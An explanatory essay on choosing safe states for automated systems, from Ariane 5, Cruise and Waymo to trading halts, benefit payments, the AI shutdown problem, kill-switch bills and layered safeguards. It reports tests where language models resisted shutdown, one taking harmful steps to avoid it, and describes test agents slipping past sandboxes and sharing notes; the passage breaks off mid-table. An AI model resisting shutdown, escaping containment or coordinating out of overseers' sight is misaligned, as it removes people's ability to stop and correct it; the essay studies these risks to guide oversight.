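The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. It carried two identical guidance units, one in use and one on standby. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains that the specification required a unit to shut down after any error. The engineers had assumed that an error would come from a random hardware fault, which would leave the other unit working.

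The software, which was the same in both units, caused this error. A routine for aligning the instruments before launch kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, a feature left over from Ariane 4. The software failed to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number was too large. The standby unit shut down, and the active unit followed about a twentieth of a second later.

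The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket turned so sharply that the air tore it apart. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) puts the direct losses at about $370 million.

The inquiry concluded that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal". The alignment routine had no use in flight, so the units could have discarded its result and carried on. Restarting them was not feasible, because a unit that has shut down cannot easily recalculate which way the rocket is pointing. The inquiry recommended that sensors never stop sending their best estimates.

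Better testing could have revealed the problem. Nobody had tested the guidance units with Ariane 5's trajectory, and the engineers replaced them with software in simulations of the whole flight. They had technically valid reasons, such as the difficulty of producing accurate test signals, but the inquiry thought a less accurate test with the real units would have been better than none.

Another failsafe on the same rocket, its self-destruct system, did work. When the boosters tore loose, it blew up the rocket about 4 km above the ground, and the debris fell on swamp and savanna. Destruction was a sensible safe state because the rocket was already out of control near its launch site. The guidance units had shut down while the rocket was still flying normally, which made shutdown a terrible safe state for them.

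### Cruise and the minimal risk condition

Designers of a driverless car have to decide where it should stop when it cannot or should not finish its trip. The industry calls the stable, stopped state it should reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the name is misleading, because the standard that defines the term requires a stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that makes the risk as low as possible.

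On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and stopped with her underneath. Less than a tenth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The engineering firm Exponent investigated for the company, and Cruise (2024) filed the report with a Californian regulator. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. After a collision, the car's software could make an emergency stop or, if the collision seemed less severe, stop in the outermost lane. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used to locate objects had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view. The software wrongly placed her beside the car, classified the collision as a side impact and selected the milder response.

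The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software did not classify the spot as a place to stop. The drag ended only because the car detected abnormal wheel movement and entered a degraded mode that stopped it. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

Pulling over is often sensible, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Cruise had already faced harsh criticism for cars that stalled in the street, and Koopman suggests this may have influenced the design. But remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already moving. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait for remote staff, and should not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who might be underneath.

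Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay still in similar cases (Krisher, 2023). Staying still is a better safe state after hitting a person, because blocking traffic for a few minutes does much less harm than dragging someone. But it requires a person to be available to say when the car may move.

### Waymo

Remote staff became the bottleneck for Waymo's driverless cars when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but in some cases a car requests confirmation from a remote worker before it proceeds. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of requests delayed the replies. Some cars stood at intersections while they waited. A resident told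 Fortune (2025) that five were crowding the intersection outside his apartment.

Waymo (2026) reported in a later filing with the same Californian regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Requests began to far exceed their usual level at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. Waymo says the number of stops does not measure the company's effect on traffic, because some stops had ordinary causes such as congestion.

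*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and that another blocked a unit on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. The agency accepts that the effect of the cars is hard to separate from that of the power cut, but says its staff probably missed many incidents because they were busy with the emergency.

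A small shortage of staff can cause a long delay. Suppose ten remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 20 a minute. If 25 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait 15 minutes. If the company can reduce the requests to 19 a minute before the queue forms, the staff can keep up. (These are invented figures, since Waymo's filing does not say how many people were answering.)

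Waymo has taken roughly this approach. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more information and reduces their requests. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. These changes should help in another power cut, but an earthquake could produce other kinds of request. *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Roy, 2025) reports that Koopman and another specialist, Cummings, want extra permit requirements for large fleets. San Francisco wants companies to write emergency plans, update them as their fleets grow and test them with local agencies.

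A stationary car is not in a safe state if a firefighter has to leave a fire to move it. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, Waymo apologised at a city hearing and agreed that companies rely too much on emergency crews to move disabled cars.

A car that has just hit someone should wait, even if the wait is long. When a traffic light is out, the danger is usually lower and a human driver would take her turn, so the designer can let the car do the same. The right safe state depends on what the car may have just done and on how many others are waiting.

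### Trading halts

Stock exchanges halt trading to interrupt automated decisions made too fast for people to review. American exchanges stop trading in all shares when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Response |
|---|---|
| 7% | A 15-minute halt, if it happens before 3.25 p.m. |
| 13% | Another 15-minute halt, if it happens before 3.25 p.m. |
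| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

Separate rules pause trading in a single share, usually for five minutes, if its price stays at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds.

Some evidence for short pauses comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. According to a joint report by the two main market regulators, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system paused trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, and the price began to recover after trading resumed. Many individual shares had no such pause, and some sold for a cent and others for $100,000.

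Market-wide trading halts took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. This is plausible, but the group was judging rules that its own members operated under, and nobody can observe how prices would have moved without the halts.

China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The rules ended trading early on two of their first four days, the second time after less than half an hour, and the regulator suspended them. A likely explanation is the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt stops them from trading. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing show with a mathematical model how an approaching halt can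 lower prices and make them more volatile. China's thresholds were also only two percentage points apart, so a little more selling after the first halt was enough to close the market.

Halting trading in individual shares can also cause problems elsewhere in the market. On 24 August 2015 American exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, and traders then struggled to price funds that held the paused shares. Each halt followed its rule, but the exchanges had to consider the combined effect of all the halts.

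A market-wide halt also won't stop a single faulty program if the index hardly moves. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. The firm needed its own trigger, such as a limit on the total value of its orders, and someone ready to disconnect the software.

Trading halts suit stock markets because most people can wait 15 minutes to sell a share. Exchanges also control the restart by collecting orders and reopening with an auction at a single price. A hospital could not safely halt its supply of medicines in the same way.

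### The safe default for a benefit

If a city switches off faulty software that pays benefits, it still has to decide what to do about Friday's payments. It faces the same choice when the software works but can't determine whether a claim is valid. "Stop" could mean stopping the software or stopping the payments, which have very different consequences for a tenant who needs the benefits to pay rent.

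Suppose that wrongly stopping a benefit costs $3,000 in missed rent, debt, hardship and the work of putting it right, while wrongly paying it costs $800. These are assumed figures that include losses to everyone, not only to the city. If $p$ is the probability that the claim is invalid, stopping has the lower expected cost when

$$(1-p) \times \$3{,}000 < p \times \$800$$

which gives

$$p > \frac{3{,}000}{3{,}000+800} \approx 0.79$$

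| Probability that the claim is invalid | Expected cost of stopping | Expected cost of paying |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1,500 | $400 |
| 70% | $900 | $560 |
| 79% | $630 | $632 |
| 90% | $300 | $720 |

A program that stopped every claim it considered more likely invalid than valid would therefore do a lot of avoidable harm. If the probability that a claim is invalid is below about 79%, the safe default is to keep paying and refer the case to a person. Robodebt used the opposite default when it treated a recipient's silence as confirmation of a debt.

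Referral can also be the best choice above 79%, the point at which stopping the benefit becomes better than paying it. If a review costs $150, including any money wrongly paid in the meantime, and always reaches the right answer, it is cheaper than stopping the benefit at any probability below 95%. Reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the range, but a city with competent reviewers should usually still set its threshold for automatic stops above 79%.

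The calculation also requires the program's probabilities to be accurate. Among claims that it rates 90% likely to be invalid, about 90% should be invalid. If the true share is 70%, stopping those benefits costs an average of $900 per claim, compared with $560 for paying them. The city can check the probabilities by having staff investigate a random sample of claims at each level of confidence.

Leaving things unchanged is not always the safe state. For someone already on a benefit, no change means payments continue, but a first-time applicant with no savings gets nothing until the city decides. Under the same assumed costs the threshold is still 79%, so the equivalent default for her is a provisional payment while someone checks the claim. If a city worries that this would attract false claims, it could pay a smaller amount at first or count the extra fraud in the cost of wrongly paying.

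An average cost of $3,000 can also hide much larger losses. Dobbe describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud and a risk classification system played a part. Many families went into debt and had to sell their homes or vehicles. He argues that the model of the process should have included what a wrong classification would do to a family's finances and health. A city could set a higher cost for tenants who are already behind on rent, because it can try to recover an overpayment later but cannot easily undo an eviction.

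The developer should not choose these costs. It can estimate how likely a claim is to be invalid, but the ratio of the two costs determines how many people with valid claims may lose their income to save public money. Of every 100 benefits stopped at exactly 79% confidence, 21 would be valid. The agency that runs the program should not choose the costs alone either, because overpayments come out of its budget while much of the harm from a wrongful stop falls on claimants.

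A legislature should set the costs, or have a minister set them in public rules after hearing from claimants. An independent auditor should compare them with what happens in real cases. If the auditor found that a wrongful stop cost $10,000, the threshold would rise to about 93%. The rules would also have to respect any right to a hearing before payments stop, such as the one the US Supreme Court recognised in *Goldberg v. Kelly*.

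## Shutting down a system that pursues goals

The emergency button on a lathe works partly because the lathe runs the same way whether or not someone is about to press the button. An AI agent that plans its actions may act differently when a stop is likely, because a stop affects whether it reaches its goal.

Suppose a bank's payments agent scores 10 points for clearing a batch of invoices and nothing otherwise. If there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. If the agent can disable the switch but loses one point for doing so, disabling it is worth 10 − 1 = 9 points. An agent that picks the option with the highest score will disable the switch, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put this more briefly as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", a line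 quoted in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016).

This argument does not cover every agent. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) points out that an agent may have several goals, one of which may be to respect people's wishes. If the payments agent also lost three points for defying the bank's staff, disabling the switch would be worth only 6, so it would leave the switch alone. Whether an agent resists shutdown therefore depends on its goals and how much weight each has. Developers influence both through training but cannot simply look them up afterwards.

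### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues looked for a kind of goal that would give a machine a reason to keep its off switch. In their game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to allow it.

Say the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

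| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Defer to a human who is always right | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a human who errs 10% of the time | 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 | 4.6 |

Deferring to the human is best for the robot because her decision carries information. She stops the robot mostly when its action would have been bad for her, so it loses little by letting her. It would have no such reason to accept a random interruption, such as a lightning strike. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, the robot never gains by disabling the off switch, and it strictly prefers to defer as long as it thinks the action might be either good or bad for her.

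The result changes when the robot is confident and the human is fallible. If the robot is 98% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 9.4. Deferring to the human who errs 10% of the time is worth 8.78, because she is now more likely to block a good action than to catch a bad one. The robot therefore acts without her. In general, if $p$ is its confidence that the action is good, it bypasses her when

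$$30p - 20 > 11p - 2, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \tfrac{18}{19} \approx 0.95$$

Below about 18% confidence it switches itself off, so it defers to her only between those two figures.

A flat 10% error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their version, the human allows an action of value $U$ with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

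where a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable human. If she wrongly blocks the +10 action 10% of the time, this formula implies that she lets the −20 action through only once in 82 times. But even with this more careful human, deferring is worth only about 8.8 to the robot that is 98% sure, so it still acts alone.

They also derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value form a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Its gain from deferring, compared with its next best option, is

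$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

The first term is the robot's uncertainty multiplied by how closely the human's decisions track the action's value. The second term is the strength of the robot's opinion multiplied by the chance, $\Pr(C)$, that the human overrules it. When $\Delta$ is negative, the robot stops deferring.

An AI system should sometimes deny a person an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler one. The danger is that an overconfident robot would also deny an off switch to a competent adult.

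### Objections to the game

The robot in the game already has the goal of benefiting the human. Giving a machine that goal is a large part of the alignment problem, so the game shows what would follow from doing this, but not how to do it.

The robot may also grow more certain of the human's preferences as it learns about her, until it has no reason to wait for her decisions. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. It would be harmless if the robot had learned her preferences correctly, but Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a programmer's mistake in describing the possible goals can remove the incentive to obey. People want an off switch mainly in case someone makes such a mistake.

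Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes a different restriction. It argues that the bell curve and the error formula are usually unrealistic, and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The choice depends on five statistics, which someone still has to estimate for real people.

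A designer cannot solve these problems by programming in extra uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss in usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### Corrigibility and safe interruptibility

Nate Soares and colleagues took a different approach in *Corrigibility* (2015). They wanted an agent to accept correction even if its goals were wrong. By their definition, a corrigible agent:

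- tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as the shutdown button, if they break;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

One way to pursue the first requirement is to compensate the agent for stopping. Suppose the payments agent expects 10 points if it carries on. If a shutdown gives it 8 points, it gains by preventing the shutdown. If a shutdown gives it 12, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening the staff. At exactly 10, it is indifferent between carrying on and shutting down. Soares and colleagues showed how to build this kind of indifference into an agent's goals, but an indifferent agent also has no reason to repair a broken button or to make sure any new program it creates has a shutdown button. They left meeting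 all the requirements as an open problem.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, examines what an agent learns from being interrupted. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route beside a busy road or a long one through a park, and staff often stop it beside the road to let children pass. If the robot learns from the average result of each route, interruptions included, it may come to prefer the park, which nobody intended. In a worse case, it might learn to avoid the staff.

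Some learning methods do not have this problem. An "off-policy" method estimates the value of the best available actions even when the robot is doing something else, so a forced stop does not count against the road. Orseau and Armstrong proved that such methods can learn the best behaviour as though nobody had interfered, provided that interruptions leave the robot enough opportunity to explore. Their result covers the side effects of stopping a robot during training, but a capable agent that already understands its off switch could still work out that disabling the switch would help it achieve its goal.

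### Thornley's theorem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley explains in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) why it is hard to design an agent that leaves its shutdown button alone. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. At some point the agent can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely.

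Thornley proves that an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. Most of his six assumptions are ordinary consistency requirements. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. A more contentious assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. Even a slight preference is then enough to make it interfere. Since an agent can usually achieve more by continuing to run, most competent agents would try to prevent a press.

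Thorstad accepts the proof but thinks it omits the important fact that people normally ask an agent to stop. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it finds on walks, but it drops them when told to. An urgent request to stop is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may object to defying a request even if it doesn't care about buttons themselves. This is a good reply for an agent that takes people's warnings seriously, but it is weaker for one like the robot that was 98% sure, which hears the warning and concludes that the human is probably mistaken.

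Thornley's own solution is to train agents that have no preference between a shorter and a longer run. Such an agent may prefer one way of spending an hour to another, but it does not prefer two hours to one. Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried this with small agents that collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button makes the game longer. They scored each agent on two measures:

- Neutrality is the entropy of the game's length, $-\sum_l \Pr(l)\log_2 \Pr(l)$. With two possible lengths, it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the agent ends up with each of them half the time.
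- Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects, as a share of the most it could have collected in a game of that length.

Agents trained with a specially designed reward came close to the maximum scores for both usefulness and neutrality. Thorstad objects that the method sacrifices performance. If the short game offers one coin and the long game 100, a perfectly neutral agent that collects every coin it can gets a full score for usefulness but averages only 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent lengthens the game and takes all 100. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. The loss may matter less in an office, where a manager can decide how long the agent runs, so it does not need to extend its own working time. The coin-grid experiments do not show whether the training would work for an agent that reads email and writes software.

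Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) argue separately that training itself makes resistance to shutdown likely. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training, and Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any of them. For each goal that favours shutdown in some unfamiliar situation, there is another that fits the training equally well but favours staying on. It results from swapping the value of being off with the value of a state the agent could keep returning to. With ten such states, only about one goal in eleven would favour shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because models apply what they have learned to new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino one. His objection seems right for situations that resemble the training, but nobody can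 be sure which situations a very capable agent will encounter.

### Whether current models accept shutdown

The theory concerns idealised agents, and tests on language models have had mixed results. In the most comprehensive study Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that a shutdown was coming. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer further questions. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

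These rates fell when the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown. GPT-5 then resisted in 0% of trials and o3 in 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. A clearer version of the instruction reduced Grok 4's rate only to 67%. When the researchers put shutdown above every other instruction, the rate fell to 2%.

The main dispute is whether the models resisted shutdown to protect themselves or to finish the problems they had been assigned. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained exactly what complying involved. It also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them. A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted more after being told this. Confusion between the instructions to finish the problems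 and to accept the shutdown looks like the better explanation for these models.

Thorstad adds that Schlatter and colleagues used a single task in which continuing did no harm, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model. He reads the results for the other twelve models as evidence against widespread resistance. He also discusses a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4, working in a fictional company, took harmful steps to get a planned shutdown cancelled. He accepts that some models resist in some situations, but argues that this is weak evidence that future systems would resist when resisting would cause a catastrophe.

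This is a reasonable criticism of arguments about human extinction, but a bank has a lower threshold for concern, because an agent that keeps working after being told to stop can still empty an account, even if it is only confused. The reason a model resists shutdown matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Clearer instructions may be enough for a confused model, but Grok 4 still resisted in most trials after Schlatter and colleagues clarified theirs. All the models in the shutdown tests date from 2025 or earlier and have been superseded, so the percentages may not describe the agents now in use.

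An operator can also stop an agent without its cooperation. The bank can cancel the payments agent's login and cut off the computers that run it, using controls outside the agent's reach. This works as long as the agent cannot alter those controls or move its work elsewhere, so the bank has to test the controls as well as the agent.

### Legal duties to keep a stop function

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For a system that handles benefit payments, a safe state may mean handing the work to a person, so a button that only cuts the power may not comply. The article gives the ability to stop the system to the deployer's staff. Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose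 model.

California's legislature passed a bill with a broader duty, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training and of every copy under their control. They would have had to describe in advance when they would use a shutdown and consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it would limit innovation, as CalMatters reported.

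Two years later, Newsom promoted a stronger power. In November 2026 a panel he had appointed recommended that state officials be able to order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Large developers would also have to show that they can shut down their models. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that developers would have to plan shutdowns with cloud computing providers, and that independent experts would regularly test whether models could resist a shutdown or copy themselves to other servers. The legislature has yet to turn these recommendations into law.

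US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Such a company would have to maintain the ability to stop its system, and the Department of Homeland Security could order the company to stop it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee on 26 November.

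Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would let companies decide whether to use the kill switch. His attempt to fast-track the bill failed in September when Senator Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that analyses prescriptions, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that if switches are mandatory, companies may do no more than meet the government's minimum standard instead of competing on safety.

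### Who may order a stop, and on what grounds

The introductory summary of Klaassen and Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) calls it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when. The proposals differ on these questions.

| Law or proposal | Who decides | Grounds | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | Left to her judgement | None specified |
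| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer | Conditions the developer sets in advance | None specified for a shutdown |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" has occurred | Reconsideration, then a federal appeals court |
| California panel (recommendation) | State officials, if the company fails to act | An imminent catastrophic threat | Courts, with the order in force meanwhile |

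A developer can usually stop its own system fastest and knows most about it, but loses money by stopping it. That is a good reason to give an official a reserve power to shut the system down. An official can misuse that power, for example against a company that has criticised the government, so the grounds for using it and the review of its use matter a great deal.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists the grounds for an order. They include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment of a system's actions from monitoring, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million of economic damage. Another ground is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

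These grounds are both too narrow and too broad. The secretary may issue an order only after an incident "has occurred", so evidence of a coming disaster would not be enough by itself. But almost any misbehaving agent, even one that books the wrong hotel, could be described as pursuing an unintended goal, though the response would have to be proportionate. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others, so it might not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

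The bill would give a company 15 days to report an incident to the department. That is too slow for an emergency power, since officials can't stop a system they haven't heard about. California's panel would shorten the state's own 15-day deadline to 48 hours.

After an order, the company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would then have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. A request for reconsideration would not suspend the order, which makes sense if the system is dangerous. But the bill sets no expiry date for an order, and only the company gets these rights of review. A hospital that relies on the system could not use the bill to ask for an exception. A safer rule would make an emergency order expire after a week or two unless a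 court confirmed it, and let the people who depend on the system give evidence.

### Copies and dependent services

A developer can stop a model only on computers it controls, so it cannot stop a copy that someone has downloaded. Al Bayan reports that California's panel acknowledges this difficulty. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point says that AI now runs on phones, laptops and networks, and that people would have to find all of it before they could shut it down. A shutdown law therefore gives much less protection against models that anyone can download. The developer's last chance to control such a model may be the decision to release it.

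The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve the model's weights after a shutdown order. Investigators could then find out what went wrong, and the company could restart the system if the order proved mistaken. A thief could steal the preserved copy, or an employee could restart it, so the company would have to guard it. The department could verify the shutdown through inspections and the system's operating records.

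A shutdown also harms people who depend on the system. One executive told ITPro that small firms are especially exposed because they often rely on a single model. When writing its rules, the department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require gradual measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. An earlier version would keep a hospital's appointments running if the fault was new, but not if both versions shared it.

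Customers can prepare without waiting for Congress. TechTarget reports that some companies already put terms resembling a kill switch into their contracts with AI suppliers. A hospital could also switch off its AI system for an hour on a quiet day to see whether its staff can manage without it.

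## Combining safeguards that can each fail

A stop button helps only if somebody notices the fault in time and presses it. Any single safeguard can fail, so organisations that handle money or dangerous work usually have several. Banks have long arranged their work so that they do not have to trust any one employee completely, and many of their methods have counterparts in the design of AI systems.

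### From the bank to the machine

An AI agent can be given narrow permissions, much as a clerk may be allowed to pay bills but not change a customer's address. Software can enforce these limits more exactly than a supervisor could and cancel the permissions when the task ends. But a clerk also understands unwritten limits, while an agent that is stuck on a task may try to get into every system it can find. Two agents that are each fairly harmless can also leak customers' files together if one can read the files and the other can send email.

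For AI agents, the equivalent of requiring two signatures on a cheque is separate approval, in which the payment system releases money only after a second program or person approves with its own key. The key works as well for machines as for people. But the two-signature rule also relies on a colleague who may refuse to help a dishonest clerk and report her, so approval by a second copy of the same agent is a much weaker safeguard.

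Constitutions divide power among a legislature, a government and courts. A bank could similarly let only the builder change its AI agent, only an operator run it, and an auditor read both their records without being able to alter them. Passwords can enforce this division, but they do not give anyone a reason to stand up to the others. James Madison wanted the US Constitution to make ambition counteract ambition, and judges have secure posts that let them rule against the government. An auditor who hopes for another contract from the builder has no such security. The largest AI developers often build, run and test their models themselves.

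Staged release puts an AI agent on probation, much like a new clerk, by starting with a few customers and low payment limits. Even if the agent makes 300 payments without a mistake, its true error rate could still be about 1% (the usual 95% upper confidence limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials). At 100,000 payments a month, that would mean about 1,000 mistakes. Unlike a clerk, an agent can also change overnight when its developer updates it, and the staged release ought to start again after each update.

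A tamper-resistant log is the equivalent of careful bookkeeping. Each entry includes a code calculated from the previous entry, so if someone changes an old entry, the next one's code no longer matches. The bank also keeps a copy where the agent cannot reach it. These measures protect entries from later changes, but they don't prevent false entries from being written in the first place. Bank ledgers are reliable partly because customers keep their own records and complain when the two differ. An agent's log similarly needs to be compared with a record from another source.

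A bank can cancel an AI agent's login for every copy at once, much as a regulator can take away a doctor's licence. Hospitals can check whether a doctor has lost her licence, but an agent that has copied another password or created a new account can carry on after the bank cancels the original login.

In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) goes much further and proposes sixteen kinds of institution for large societies of AI agents, based on the sociology of Talcott Parsons. Ruan concedes that agents which have learned to deceive will treat institutions as obstacles to get around, so designers cannot assume that agents will comply. This is the main weakness of all the translations above, since human institutions work partly because most people inside them accept the rules.

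### The arithmetic of shared faults

Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of failures. If the misses are independent, so that one makes the others no more likely, all three miss the same failure 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. Now add a 2% chance of a common-cause failure, a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once, such as a stolen password that opens all three systems. The combined miss rate becomes

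$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.001 \approx 0.021$$

or about 2.1%, which is 21 times as high. A fourth safeguard of the same quality would reduce it only to 2.01%. Halving the chance of the shared fault would reduce it to 1.1%, so a designer should usually look for shared faults before adding another layer.

Copies of one model are especially likely to share faults because they have the same weights and training. Suppose one copy misses 10% of fraudulent payments, and half of those misses come from blind spots that every copy shares. The other half are random, because chance plays a part in what each copy produces. Adding a second and third copy would catch nearly all the random misses, but the three together would still miss about 5% of the frauds.

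Buying the second model from another developer helps, but the two models can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of benchmark results. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found a similar problem with human programmers in 1986. They tested 27 versions of a program that students had written separately from the same specification, and different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A bank's safeguards are more independent when they are of different kinds, such as a payment limit, a model that looks for fraud and an employee who telephones the payee.

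The 0.1% figure also describes a single attempt. If 1,200 agents each have a 0.1% chance of getting past the safeguards, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.999^{1200} \approx 0.70$$

If the successful agent can tell the others how it did it, they no longer need luck.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way past their restrictions and shared it with one another. The tests measured how well models could exploit security flaws, so OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public products from helping with hacking. It relied instead on sandboxes, isolated computing environments that were meant to keep the agents from reaching one another or the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the following sequence of events.

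| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave one another notes in a shared software store, and some reach the internet. An internal team sees some of this. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Staff trace it to a hacking test but advise that the test need not stop. |
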